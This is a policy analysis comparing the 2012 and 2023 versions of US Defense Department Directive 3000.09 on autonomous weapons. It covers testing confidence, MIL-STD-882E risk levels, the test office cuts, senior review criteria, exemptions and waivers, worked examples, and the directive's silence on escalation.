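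The 2023 version drops the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after losing contact. Its definitions partly replace that rule, since a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and counts as autonomous. But the old rule also covered a drone that picked new targets by accident. The definitions depend on what a weapon is intended to do, so only the general duty to minimize failures now covers that case.

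### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive states that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, stay within their limits and resist failure. The 2023 version replaced "will ensure" with "will provide sufficient confidence". No test program could ensure these results, because tests cover only a sample of what a weapon might do.

Showing that a weapon rarely fails takes many trials. If it has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 flawless trials rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate above 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million flawless trials, which is possible in simulation but not with real missiles.

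The directive contains no figure for "sufficient". But the 2023 version makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, so the department at least expected such figures to exist.

The 2023 version also continues the safeguards after a weapon enters service. The military services have to monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. Before fielding, senior officials check that a monitoring regime covers the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. Tests have to confirm that autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct a fault that appears in combat. Rapid reprogramming is in tension with the retesting rules, because each correction is a software change that may introduce new faults. The directive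 requires both and doesn't specify which takes priority in a war.

Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's five ethical principles of 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses throughout a system's life, so a drone tested against radars at sea would need new tests before it could be used against radars in a city.

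### Rigor in proportion to consequences

The directive requires safety features and test plans to be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or, in the 2023 version, of interference by unauthorized parties. A jammer that blocks the wrong radio usually does less harm than a missile that hits the wrong ship, so the jammer needs less protection and testing.

For system safety, the 2023 version cites Military Standard 882E, which provides a way to rank consequences. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as the standard is titled, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Any one of the harms in a row is enough to put a mishap in that category:

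| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant damage | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant damage | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness that costs a workday or more | Reversible moderate damage | $100,000 to under $1 million |
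| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workday | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

Take a hypothetical defensive gun on a ship whose software might mistake a friendly helicopter for an incoming missile. The crew of the helicopter could die, so the severity is catastrophic. Analysts then choose one of six probability levels. If they judge the mishap unlikely but possible during the life of one gun, the level is D, "remote". For catastrophic mishaps, the standard's matrix assigns these risk levels:

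| Probability | Risk level if catastrophic |
|---|---|
| A, Frequent | High |
| B, Probable | High |
| C, Occasional | High |
| D, Remote | Serious |
| E, Improbable | Medium |
| F, Eliminated | Eliminated |

The gun's code is therefore 1D, a serious risk. Under the standard, the engineers should first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they should turn to changes that reduce the risk, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. They might program the gun not to fire at anything flying slower than a set speed. If this makes the mishap so unlikely that they can assume it will never happen with that gun, the code becomes 1E, a medium risk. The E stands for "improbable", which generally means a probability of less than one in a million. The severity stays at 1 because shooting down a helicopter would still kill its crew.

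The crew could also learn to switch off automatic mode when helicopters are flying. But the standard advises against relying on training and procedures alone for catastrophic or critical hazards, and training can never reclassify a hazard as "eliminated". An official has to accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. If that risk is still serious or high, a representative of the weapon's users also has to agree formally.

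The standard describes each probability level both for a single item and for a fleet. "Remote" means unlikely but possible for one gun, and unlikely but reasonably to be expected for a whole fleet. An official who accepts the 1D risk across the Navy therefore accepts that a gun will probably shoot down a friendly helicopter at some point.

Software is also rated for its degree of autonomy. This rating and severity together determine how deeply engineers have to analyze and test the code. Greater autonomy therefore directly raises the required rigor, whereas the directive's own sliding standard depends only on consequences.

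The severity scale puts any mishap that kills someone in its highest category, catastrophic. The Tornado shootdown, which killed two people, and the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, which killed 290, would both fall in that category. Most lethal weapons can kill at least one person by mistake, so the scale does little to distinguish a small armed drone from a long-range missile. A service may formally approve a tailored version with more categories. As written, the scale measures harm to people, the environment and budgets, but not an opponent's military or political reaction.

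The 2023 directive cites the May 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E, the department's system safety standard, which the department amended on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalog entry, lists the amended text as the current edition. According to Hales's conference presentation, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), the amendment added civilian harm to the standard's aims and defined it to include, as far as practicable, effects on essential services that civilians depend on. That would cover a hospital that loses power after a strike, a case the directive's glossary leaves unclear. But Hales listed no change to the severity categories, so the power loss would affect a severity rating only through the resulting deaths, injuries, environmental damage or cost. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E*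 (2024) that a department working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a successor, 882F.

### Whether testing can find every failure

In his 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre made one of the main objections to relying on tests. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow attributed these accidents to interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

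White's death, as Hawley told it, fits this theory well. It involved a false missile track, an order to get ready and the automatic mode. None of the three was dangerous by itself, and a tester would have had to think of them all together.

The number of combinations grows very fast. A weapon with only ten independent on-off settings has 1,024 operating states and more than a million possible transitions between them, not counting differences in weather, terrain or enemy action. An opponent will also look for combinations that testers missed and has every reason to hide them until a war begins. The calculation with 300 flawless trials assumes that combat resembles the trials, which a capable opponent will try to prevent.

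Scharre also argued that autonomy can increase the damage a fault does. A person who fires a weapon wrongly may notice and stop, but an autonomous weapon may repeat the error until somebody intervenes, and every copy with the same software may make it at the same time. He therefore measured the danger partly by how much harm a weapon could cause before people regained control.

The reply is that no single safeguard has to catch everything. If design, testing and a supervising operator each independently miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. Monitoring should then find some of those. Organizations can also run dangerous, complex operations with few accidents by practicing constantly and routinely reporting small errors, as the US Navy does on its aircraft carriers.

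The weak point in this reply is its assumption that safeguards fail independently. In the Tornado shootdown, identification and communications had both failed before the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire, and the crew had been trained to trust the system. An enemy can also defeat several safeguards with one action, since jamming a drone's link removes both the operator's view and the ability to abort. Nor can anyone practice against an opponent's secret countermeasures the way carrier crews practice every day in the conditions they work in.

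Layers of safeguards can make accidents rare, but nobody can establish how rare before a war. By changing "ensure" to "sufficient confidence", the Department concedes much of Scharre's point. The directive's limits on time and area are probably its best answer to the rest of his argument, because they cap the harm from a fault even if nobody foresaw it. But a limit that exists only in software can fail along with the software, so a drone with twenty minutes of fuel is safer in this respect than one with nine hours of fuel and a programmed twenty-minute limit.

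### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The 2023 directive gives the director five duties:

- overseeing realistic standards for operational tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons
- evaluating whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards
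- setting standards for collecting data after fielding
- helping to arrange the monitoring that shows when a weapon needs more tests
- approving operational and live-fire test plans for major programs and others that the office oversees

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) also ended contractor support, at least temporarily, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. Hegseth justified the cuts by saying redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons.

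Counts of the office's earlier staff differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half of its civilians.

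The number of weapon programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). That is about two programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and nearly six after. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that remaining staff had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

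GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but warned that weapons may reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The warning rests largely on interviews with the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size but would also know what they no longer have time to check.

The cuts affect the office's five duties differently. Two of them, evaluating weapons and approving test plans, apply mostly to programs on the office's oversight list, so they shrink as the list does. The 2023 directive still requires full testing of weapons off the list, but the service that wants the weapon tests it without the office's independent check. The letter to Hegseth also refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities.

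This matters most for weapons that the department buys through its "middle tier" route for rapid prototyping and fielding. As of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the letter. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. A weapon whose software changes every few weeks needs iterative testing and early involvement of testers, but in a separate review in December 2025, GAO found that department policies for middle-tier and major programs largely lacked such practices.

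The other three duties cover autonomous weapons generally, but they are vulnerable because they come only from the directive, and Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions". The memo doesn't list those functions. Read literally, the order could end the office's work on data collection and monitoring after fielding, which the department had added to the directive two years earlier. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the director's statutory duties, but that doesn't protect duties that rest on the directive alone.

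Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter and to Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Those reports described the faults that testers found in major weapons. By law, if the director classifies an annual report, Congress must still receive an unclassified version.

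## How the senior review works and what changed in 2023

Some autonomous weapons must pass a senior review as well as perform well in tests. Three of the department's most senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it is fielded, or put into operational use. At each stage, any one of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

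### The 2012 procedure

Whether a weapon needed the review depended on its intended use. In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted three groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as those on unmanned platforms would not pick new targets after losing contact with their operators
- human-supervised autonomous weapons for the local defense of crewed bases, ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", unless they select people as targets
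- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

A time-critical attack leaves a person too little time to choose targets, and a saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than a person can handle. Any other autonomous weapon needed the review, including one that goes out to search for targets.

The service or agency that wanted such a weapon had to submit it to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the highest-ranking US officer. Before formal development, these officials had only a design and some plans to judge. They had to make sure of five things:

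- The design let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.
- The weapon would finish its engagements in the intended time, or else stop or seek the operator's input.
- Its safety features and its protection against tampering and hacking addressed the danger of failures.
- The service had plans for realistic tests, including tests against enemy action.
- Lawyers had completed a preliminary legal review.

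Before fielding, the same officials checked six things, most of which required evidence instead of plans. Suppose the Army had proposed a drone that searches for enemy radar trucks. At the development stage, the officials could check that the design included an abort control and that the Army planned to test it against jamming. At the fielding stage, they could check whether ordinary crews had managed to abort attacks in those tests. They also had to confirm that training was adequate, that operators could understand the controls, and that lawyers had finished a full legal review.

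If the military need was urgent, the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these requirements, except for the legal review.

The 2012 directive did not give program managers definitions of "formal development" or "fielding". According to Scharre, it also did not make clear how to start a review or where to ask whether a weapon needed one. No step in the ordinary procurement process required anyone to ask, so a weapon that needed the review could have missed it because no one knew it was required.

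### The 2023 procedure

Under the 2023 directive, the process starts with a written decision about whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. The Department of Defense's acquisition chief is responsible for making sure procurement rules require this record, which programs should complete before formal development and again before fielding. If the weapon is not exempt, the service sends a request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. A working group helps prepare the case for the three officials who make the decision.

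| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approvers before fielding | Same three officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
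| Criteria | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage; new items include risks to non-targets, AI principles and monitoring after fielding |
| Exemption for semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, with a condition about lost communications on unmanned platforms | Yes, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Exemption for supervised defensive weapons | Local defense of crewed bases and onboard defense of crewed platforms | Also networked defense of both, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
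| Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Modified weapons | No rule on when a variant of an approved weapon needs new approval | New approval if the variant differs substantially in any of five listed respects |
| Waiver | The three approvers ask the deputy secretary; the legal review is excepted | Any one of four officials may ask; no exception for the legal review |

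The change of approvers partly reflects a reorganization. In 2018 the department split the office for acquisition, technology and logistics in two, with one under secretary for research and another for purchasing. The research under secretary now votes before development, and the purchasing under secretary votes before fielding. This division of labor is sensible, but it means the research under secretary, who oversees developmental testing and sets minimum thresholds for reliability, has no vote when the test results come in. The director of operational testing has no vote at either stage.

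Replacing the chairman with the vice chairman puts the decision one step lower in the military hierarchy, and the directive gives no reason for the change. In one place, Scharre's annotations list the vice chairman as an approver in 2012, but the 2012 text names the chairman.

The department also defined when each stage begins. Formal development starts at Milestone B for major programs, when a program moves from technology development into full engineering, and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments. A service therefore can't avoid the fielding review by calling the use of a weapon in war a demonstration.

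### Risks to non-targets

One of the new criteria requires officials to verify, before formal development, that the weapon's design and planned use together account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". Scharre called this an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

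The criterion lets reviewers consider how a weapon will be used as well as how it is built. A drone that recognizes trucks by shape might be acceptable over a desert battlefield but not over a highway. If reviewers objected to its use over highways, the Army could improve the recognition software or restrict the drone to the desert.

However, "accounts for" is weak wording, because a program could account for a risk by describing it and deciding to accept it. The criterion also appears only in the list for formal development. Before fielding, officials check that testing was consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. This partly overlaps with the earlier criterion, but officials do not have to reconsider non-targets specifically once they have test results.

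### Modified weapons

The 2023 directive requires a new review at both stages if a modified version of an approved weapon differs so substantially from the original that it falls outside the scope of the approval. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures expected from an enemy. Converting a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also triggers the review, unless an exemption applies.

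Scharre called the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the rule could answer an old criticism that drones did not get a proper review when the military armed them, because it had first deployed them unarmed for surveillance.

The rule's effect depends heavily on how officials worded the first approval. Adding a new radar truck to a drone's target library would probably not require another review if they had approved the drone for attacking "ground-based air defenses", but it might if they had approved it for attacking one model of radar. The directive doesn't specify how narrow an approval should be, and a military service has an obvious interest in a broad one.

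### The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group

The 2023 directive created a permanent working group to support the reviews. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its members represent the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, the director of operational testing, and four parts of the Joint Staff: strategy, communications and cyber, force structure, and the chairman's legal counsel. Members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors.

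The group only advises. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, Horowitz described its work as gathering what senior leaders need and putting "the paper package together". Its formal task is to help them consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", which could include concerns about escalation.

If a service asks, the group also tells it whether a particular weapon needs the review. A service that has decided its weapon is exempt doesn't have to ask. It must document the decision, but the directive doesn't specify who signs the document or require anyone outside the program to check it. In 2023, Human Rights Watch asked for clarity about which person or agency determines whether a weapon needs a review.

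### Lost communications

In 2012 the condition about lost communications also determined which semi-autonomous weapons needed the senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was exempt only if it met that condition.

The 2023 directive has no such condition and removes all semi-autonomous weapons from the review. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous systems, which fits the 2012 text better than the current one.

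The deletion mainly affects weapons that might pick new targets by accident. A weapon designed to pick new targets has an autonomous mode, so it still needs the review unless another exemption applies. For example, an operator might direct a drone to a particular truck, but in trials jamming sometimes causes the drone's tracking software to drop that truck and lock onto another. The 2012 directive would have required the Army to fix the fault or take the drone to the three senior officials, but under the 2023 directive the Army can deal with the fault through ordinary testing and procurement.

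### The waiver and the legal review

The 2012 waiver clause explicitly left the legal review in place. The 2023 clause allows the deputy secretary to waive "the requirements in this section", which include the checks that a legal review is complete. Read alone, the clause would allow the department to field a weapon without a legal review.

Even with a waiver from the deputy secretary, the services must conduct legal reviews whenever they buy or modify autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. A separate paragraph of the directive, which the waiver doesn't cover, requires those reviews. It cites the department's law-of-war directive and its main acquisition directive, which apply independently. A waiver would remove the senior officials' duty to verify the legal review. It might also reduce the general counsel's involvement, because the paragraph on the services' own reviews doesn't mention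 coordination with that office. The requirements for testing and human judgment would still apply.

The change in who may request a waiver is probably more important. The 2012 directive named the three approvers, joined by "and", while the 2023 directive lists four officials joined by "or". Scharre noted that, in theory, any one of the four can now ask the deputy secretary for a waiver without the others' agreement.

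Under a literal reading of the 2012 text, a waiver could save time but could not get around an objection, because an approver who objected to a weapon could also refuse to join the request for a waiver. Under the 2023 text, if the vice chairman refuses to approve a drone, the under secretary for acquisition can ask the deputy secretary to waive the need for approval. The deputy secretary still has to find that there is an "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define.

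### Three weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a one-page flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the review. It consists of four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets equipment and defends crewed platforms or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks?
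3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that targets equipment and defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

If the answer to any of the chart's four questions is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary procurement process. Otherwise, it goes to the senior review. The chart doesn't show the waiver.

A ship's close-in defense gun, such as the Phalanx, would not need the review even if it had no earlier senior approval. It is not purely semi-autonomous, because in automatic mode it selects its own targets. But it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks, fires at equipment, and has an operator who can stop it, so the answer to question 2 is yes. Horowitz confirmed that the Phalanx doesn't need the review and explained that it is "purely defensive". A defensive purpose is necessary for the exemption but not sufficient. The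 gun would need the review if the Navy wanted it to fire automatically at swimmers approaching the hull, because the exemption doesn't cover firing at people.

Suppose the Navy puts the gun on an uncrewed barge a few miles away and links it to the ship by radio. The 2012 exemption did not cover this arrangement because it applied only to "onboard defense" of crewed platforms. The 2023 exemption includes networked defense. Scharre pointed out that sailors next to a malfunctioning gun can shut it down by hand, a safeguard the exemption no longer requires.

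Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* went further, stating that such a weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. The directive doesn't say this outright. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let operators intervene, which they can't do if the radio link is dead. But the exemption depends on the weapon's design and intended use, so it does not lapse when the link goes down. Engineers have to decide whether the gun on the barge then stops or keeps firing, and the 2023 directive lets them do so without the senior officials' approval. Stopping could leave the ship undefended during an attack, while continuing could kill the crew of a friendly helicopter.

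An operator might launch a loitering munition toward an area where enemy tanks may be hiding. The munition circles, compares its camera footage with images of one model of tank, and dives at a tank that matches. A developer might argue that this weapon is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected "tanks of this model" as the target. The 2012 directive allowed that argument because it let semi-autonomous weapons attack "specific target groups" but did not define the term.

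The 2023 definition rules out the argument because a model of tank is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It isn't defensive and it carries explosives, so the answers to the other questions are also no and it needs the review. Scharre considered this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 directive because it affects which weapons count as autonomous.

The reviewers would need to know how long the munition searches, how far it can stray, and what it does if it finds nothing. When they checked the risk to non-targets, they would have to consider that an allied army might use the same model of tank, or that the enemy might have parked one beside an occupied house. If the developer changed the munition so that an operator had to choose each tank on a video screen, it would become semi-autonomous and exempt from the review, unless it could still select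 tanks itself when the link failed.

**A guard drone for an uncrewed ship.** The Navy sends out an uncrewed ship carrying sensors, with an armed drone to protect it. The drone selects approaching boats and attacks them unless a remote operator intervenes. The answers to the first two questions are no, because the drone has an autonomous mode and the ship has no people aboard. The answer to question 3 is yes, so the drone needs no senior review. It would have needed one under the 2012 directive, because the exemption then covered only crewed platforms.

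The new exemption is broader in some ways than the one for crewed ships, because it doesn't require the defense to be local or the attack to be time-critical or saturating. It could therefore cover a guard drone that attacks a single slow boat after an operator has had ten minutes to look at it. The looser conditions for protecting a robot are odd, since saving lives is a stronger reason to let a machine choose targets. The directive gives no reason for the difference, but one possibility is that a malfunction near an uncrewed ship is less likely to hurt American sailors.

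Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He argued that almost any weapon could count as defending a drone that is operating in enemy territory. He imagined a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous gun for protection. It could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without any senior official having approved the gun. The tanks would count as equipment even though there are people inside, as would the boats that the guard drone attacks.

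The directive limits the exemption to supervised weapons and to vehicles that are "operationally deployed", and every weapon must still stay within the time and area its commander intended. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Sending the guard drone into an enemy harbor to look for boats would break that rule, but keeping it beside a robotic ship as the ship sails into the harbor might not.

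### The record of reviews

The review seems to have gone unused for at least its first nine years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

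There are several possible reasons. The Congressional Research Service, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense suggested that either no program had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. In early 2023 even the most advanced projects, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen, were still experimental and had not reached the first review. Some program may also have needed the review without anyone raising the question. The 2019 statement was only that no weapon had been "required" to undergo the review, so this remains possible.

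After the 2023 revision, officials disclosed even less. At the January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, an official who was asked whether any weapons system had undergone review declined to comment "on individual weapons systems". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic concluded that the requirement appeared never to have been used, but noted the lack of transparency.

A review may have begun by August 2023, when a senior defense expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and indicated that the details were classified. The expert was unnamed and did not mention an approval, so the remark is weak evidence that a review had begun and doesn't show its result. In September, a spokesperson again refused to discuss particular weapons. The questions had some urgency because the deputy secretary had recently launched Replicator, a plan to field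 thousands of expendable drones within two years. She insisted that its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

Congress then required the department, in the annual defense act for fiscal 2025, to report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and the last is due by the end of 2029. Each must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received waivers, and those under review, with dates for the approvals and waivers (DefenseScoop, 2024). The report may have a classified annex, according to AGORA's summary of the law, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*.

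The next year's act added a requirement that the secretary of defense notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The act also extended the yearly report to cover legal reviews. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a broader set of rules for autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

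These laws give members of Congress a way to learn whether the review works, but they don't guarantee that the public will find out. In a March 2026 primer, published almost three months after the first report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. The primer did not name any weapon that had passed the review.

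The directive's text doesn't show how many weapons have been approved, because it leaves that decision to officials who don't publish their approvals. It therefore doesn't support the inference Just Security drew from it in July 2026, that the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Just Security had found no reports that the military had deployed such weapons, and no official statement that it had not.

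### Whether the 2023 revision loosened the policy

Horowitz presented the revision as a clarification. He told reporters in January 2023 that it was "not a major policy change" and that its timing was due to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Breaking Defense reported him saying that the approval requirements had not changed. Two years later he described the reviews as a "simple checklist" based on existing rules.

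Allen's article, published by CSIS, had described the 2012 process very differently, calling it "incredibly rigorous". The two descriptions can be reconciled. Most of the criteria repeat requirements that any weapon should already meet, such as legality and adequate testing, but a program manager who meets them all on paper still has to persuade three very senior people, each of whom can refuse.

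Human Rights Watch found the revision inadequate. It objected that the waiver remained, that key terms were still ambiguous, and that the department had distinguished weapons that target equipment from those that target people mainly by loosening the rules for the first group. The last objection is partly right. The revision did add networked defense and uncrewed vehicles to the exemption, but the distinction was not new, because the 2012 directive already exempted some supervised defensive weapons if they did not select people. Human Rights Watch also wrongly described the exemption as applying to semi-autonomous systems. It applies to supervised autonomous ones, so it is more significant than the criticism suggests.

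Scharre's annotations support parts of both accounts. He judged the essence of the review "largely unchanged" and thought most of the rewriting was for clarity. But he wrote that the networked-defense clause "expands the set of supervised autonomous weapons that are permitted". The 2012 directive had not prohibited the added weapons, so more precisely, the clause expands the set that the services may field without senior approval.

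Horowitz's account fits the structure of the review better than it fits the exemptions. The guard drone needed senior approval under the 2012 directive but does not under the 2023 one, and ambiguity in the old text does not explain the change. For weapons that search for targets, the department made the policy stricter. The definition of "specific target group" prevents a developer from calling the tank-hunting munition semi-autonomous, the rule on modifications can require another review of it, and the list of criteria is longer. The revision loosened the policy for many defensive weapons and tightened it for most offensive ones, and it made waivers easier to request for both.

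Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision gives commanders and project managers a "green light" because they now know which steps to take and which criteria to meet. Scharre also said that the department was setting up the mechanics to carry out reviews. If uncertainty had discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, as Horowitz believes, a clearer procedure should lead to more proposals and more approvals, even if every criterion is stricter. Horowitz sees that as a benefit because he argues that US forces will need such weapons where an enemy can jam their communications.

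Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Her objection applies equally to both versions, because under each one three officials can approve a weapon that selects people as its targets, and the deputy secretary can waive the need for their approval.

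## Whether escalation appears anywhere in the text

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 mentions escalation. The words "crisis", "stability", "deterrence", "nuclear", "tempo" and "speed" are also missing from the policy text, review criteria and glossary of both versions. A search for "stability" in the 2023 version returns one match, inside the word "testability". "War" occurs as a separate word only in "law of war". Other countries come up as enemies or adversaries, as customers for American weapons, and in references to treaties and international law.

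These passages come closest to the missing words:

| Search word | Nearest wording | What the passage concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, tempo | "time-critical or saturation attacks" | A reason to exempt supervised defensive weapons from senior review |
| Speed | "rapidly reprogrammed" (2023 only) | How fast engineers can correct a weapon's software |
| Crisis | "urgent military need" (2012: "urgent military operational need") | A reason to waive the senior review |
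| Escalation | "unintended consequences" (2023 only) | One of the ethical principles for artificial intelligence |
| Deterrence | "determine", "determination" | Procedure |
| Nuclear | None | |

None of these passages treats speed or urgency as a danger. Both can instead be reasons to skip the senior review.

### The clauses that could restrain escalation

Some clauses could restrain escalation without naming it. The most concrete are the limits on an engagement's duration and, since 2023, its area. A drone that stays within them won't chase a target across a border and risk turning a local clash into an international one. But the limits apply to each engagement separately and depend on what the commander and operator intended. They also don't cap how often a weapon may fire back, so a gun that returns every shot within two seconds would stay within almost any time limit.

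The definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets a less obvious limit, which is that the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a weapon can do unacceptable damage in ten seconds and its operator needs thirty to stop it, it arguably isn't operator-supervised and would lose the exemptions that depend on that status. Neither glossary defines "unacceptable", though, and "damage" more naturally means wreckage and casualties than an opponent's response.

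Each version of the directive refers three times to the "potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, which determine how much protection and testing a weapon needs. Because the phrase isn't limited to physical harm, an official could reason that firing a missile at a Chinese destroyer by mistake has worse potential consequences in peacetime than in the middle of a war, and could demand more tests. But the phrase applies only to unintended engagements, so it gives the official no reason to ask what might follow an intended one.

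The requirement that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries" addresses the risk that an opponent will defeat the weapon, for example with decoys. It has less to do with escalation than it sounds. An opponent who responds by bombing the weapon's base has also adapted, but the weapon may still have worked exactly as its designers anticipated.

Rules of engagement are probably the best practical safeguard against escalation. They bind the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons, and can include political limits, such as a ban on firing first. In the 2023 version, the reviewers who approve fielding also consider rules that are "reasonably expected to be applicable", so they can plan for a future standoff. But the directive doesn't specify what the rules should contain, so it doesn't help if the commanders who write them haven't considered how two automated weapons might respond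 to each other.

The 2023 working group has the broadest mandate, because "the full range of relevant DoD interests" includes avoiding an unwanted war as well as preventing failures. Its members from the policy office and the Joint Staff's strategy directorate would probably raise the subject. However, the Joint Staff's intelligence and operations directorates and the regional commands have no members in the group, although the commands' staff may know best how a particular navy would interpret a shot. The group also considers a weapon only during a senior review or when a service asks for advice.

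### A word the Pentagon dropped

An earlier draft of one sentence in the 2023 directive did mention escalation. The sentence is the last of the department's five ethical principles for artificial intelligence, and requires AI to be "governable". The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the secretary of defense. In October 2019 the board's *AI Principles* recommended that people or automatic mechanisms be able to shut down systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

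The department adopted the principles in February 2020 but shortened this phrase to "unintended behavior", and the 2023 directive repeats the shorter wording. According to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences from the board's text to lawyers and said the final language kept the board's "spirit and intent".

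The deletion changed the literal meaning very little. "Unintended behavior" still includes unintended escalation, and the department also replaced "unintended harm or disruption" with the broader "unintended consequences". But the word "escalatory" would have prompted program managers to think about escalation, whereas "unintended behavior" may make them think only of software bugs. Even the board's draft covered only unintended behavior, so it might not have applied to a weapon that escalates because its designers programmed it to respond forcefully.

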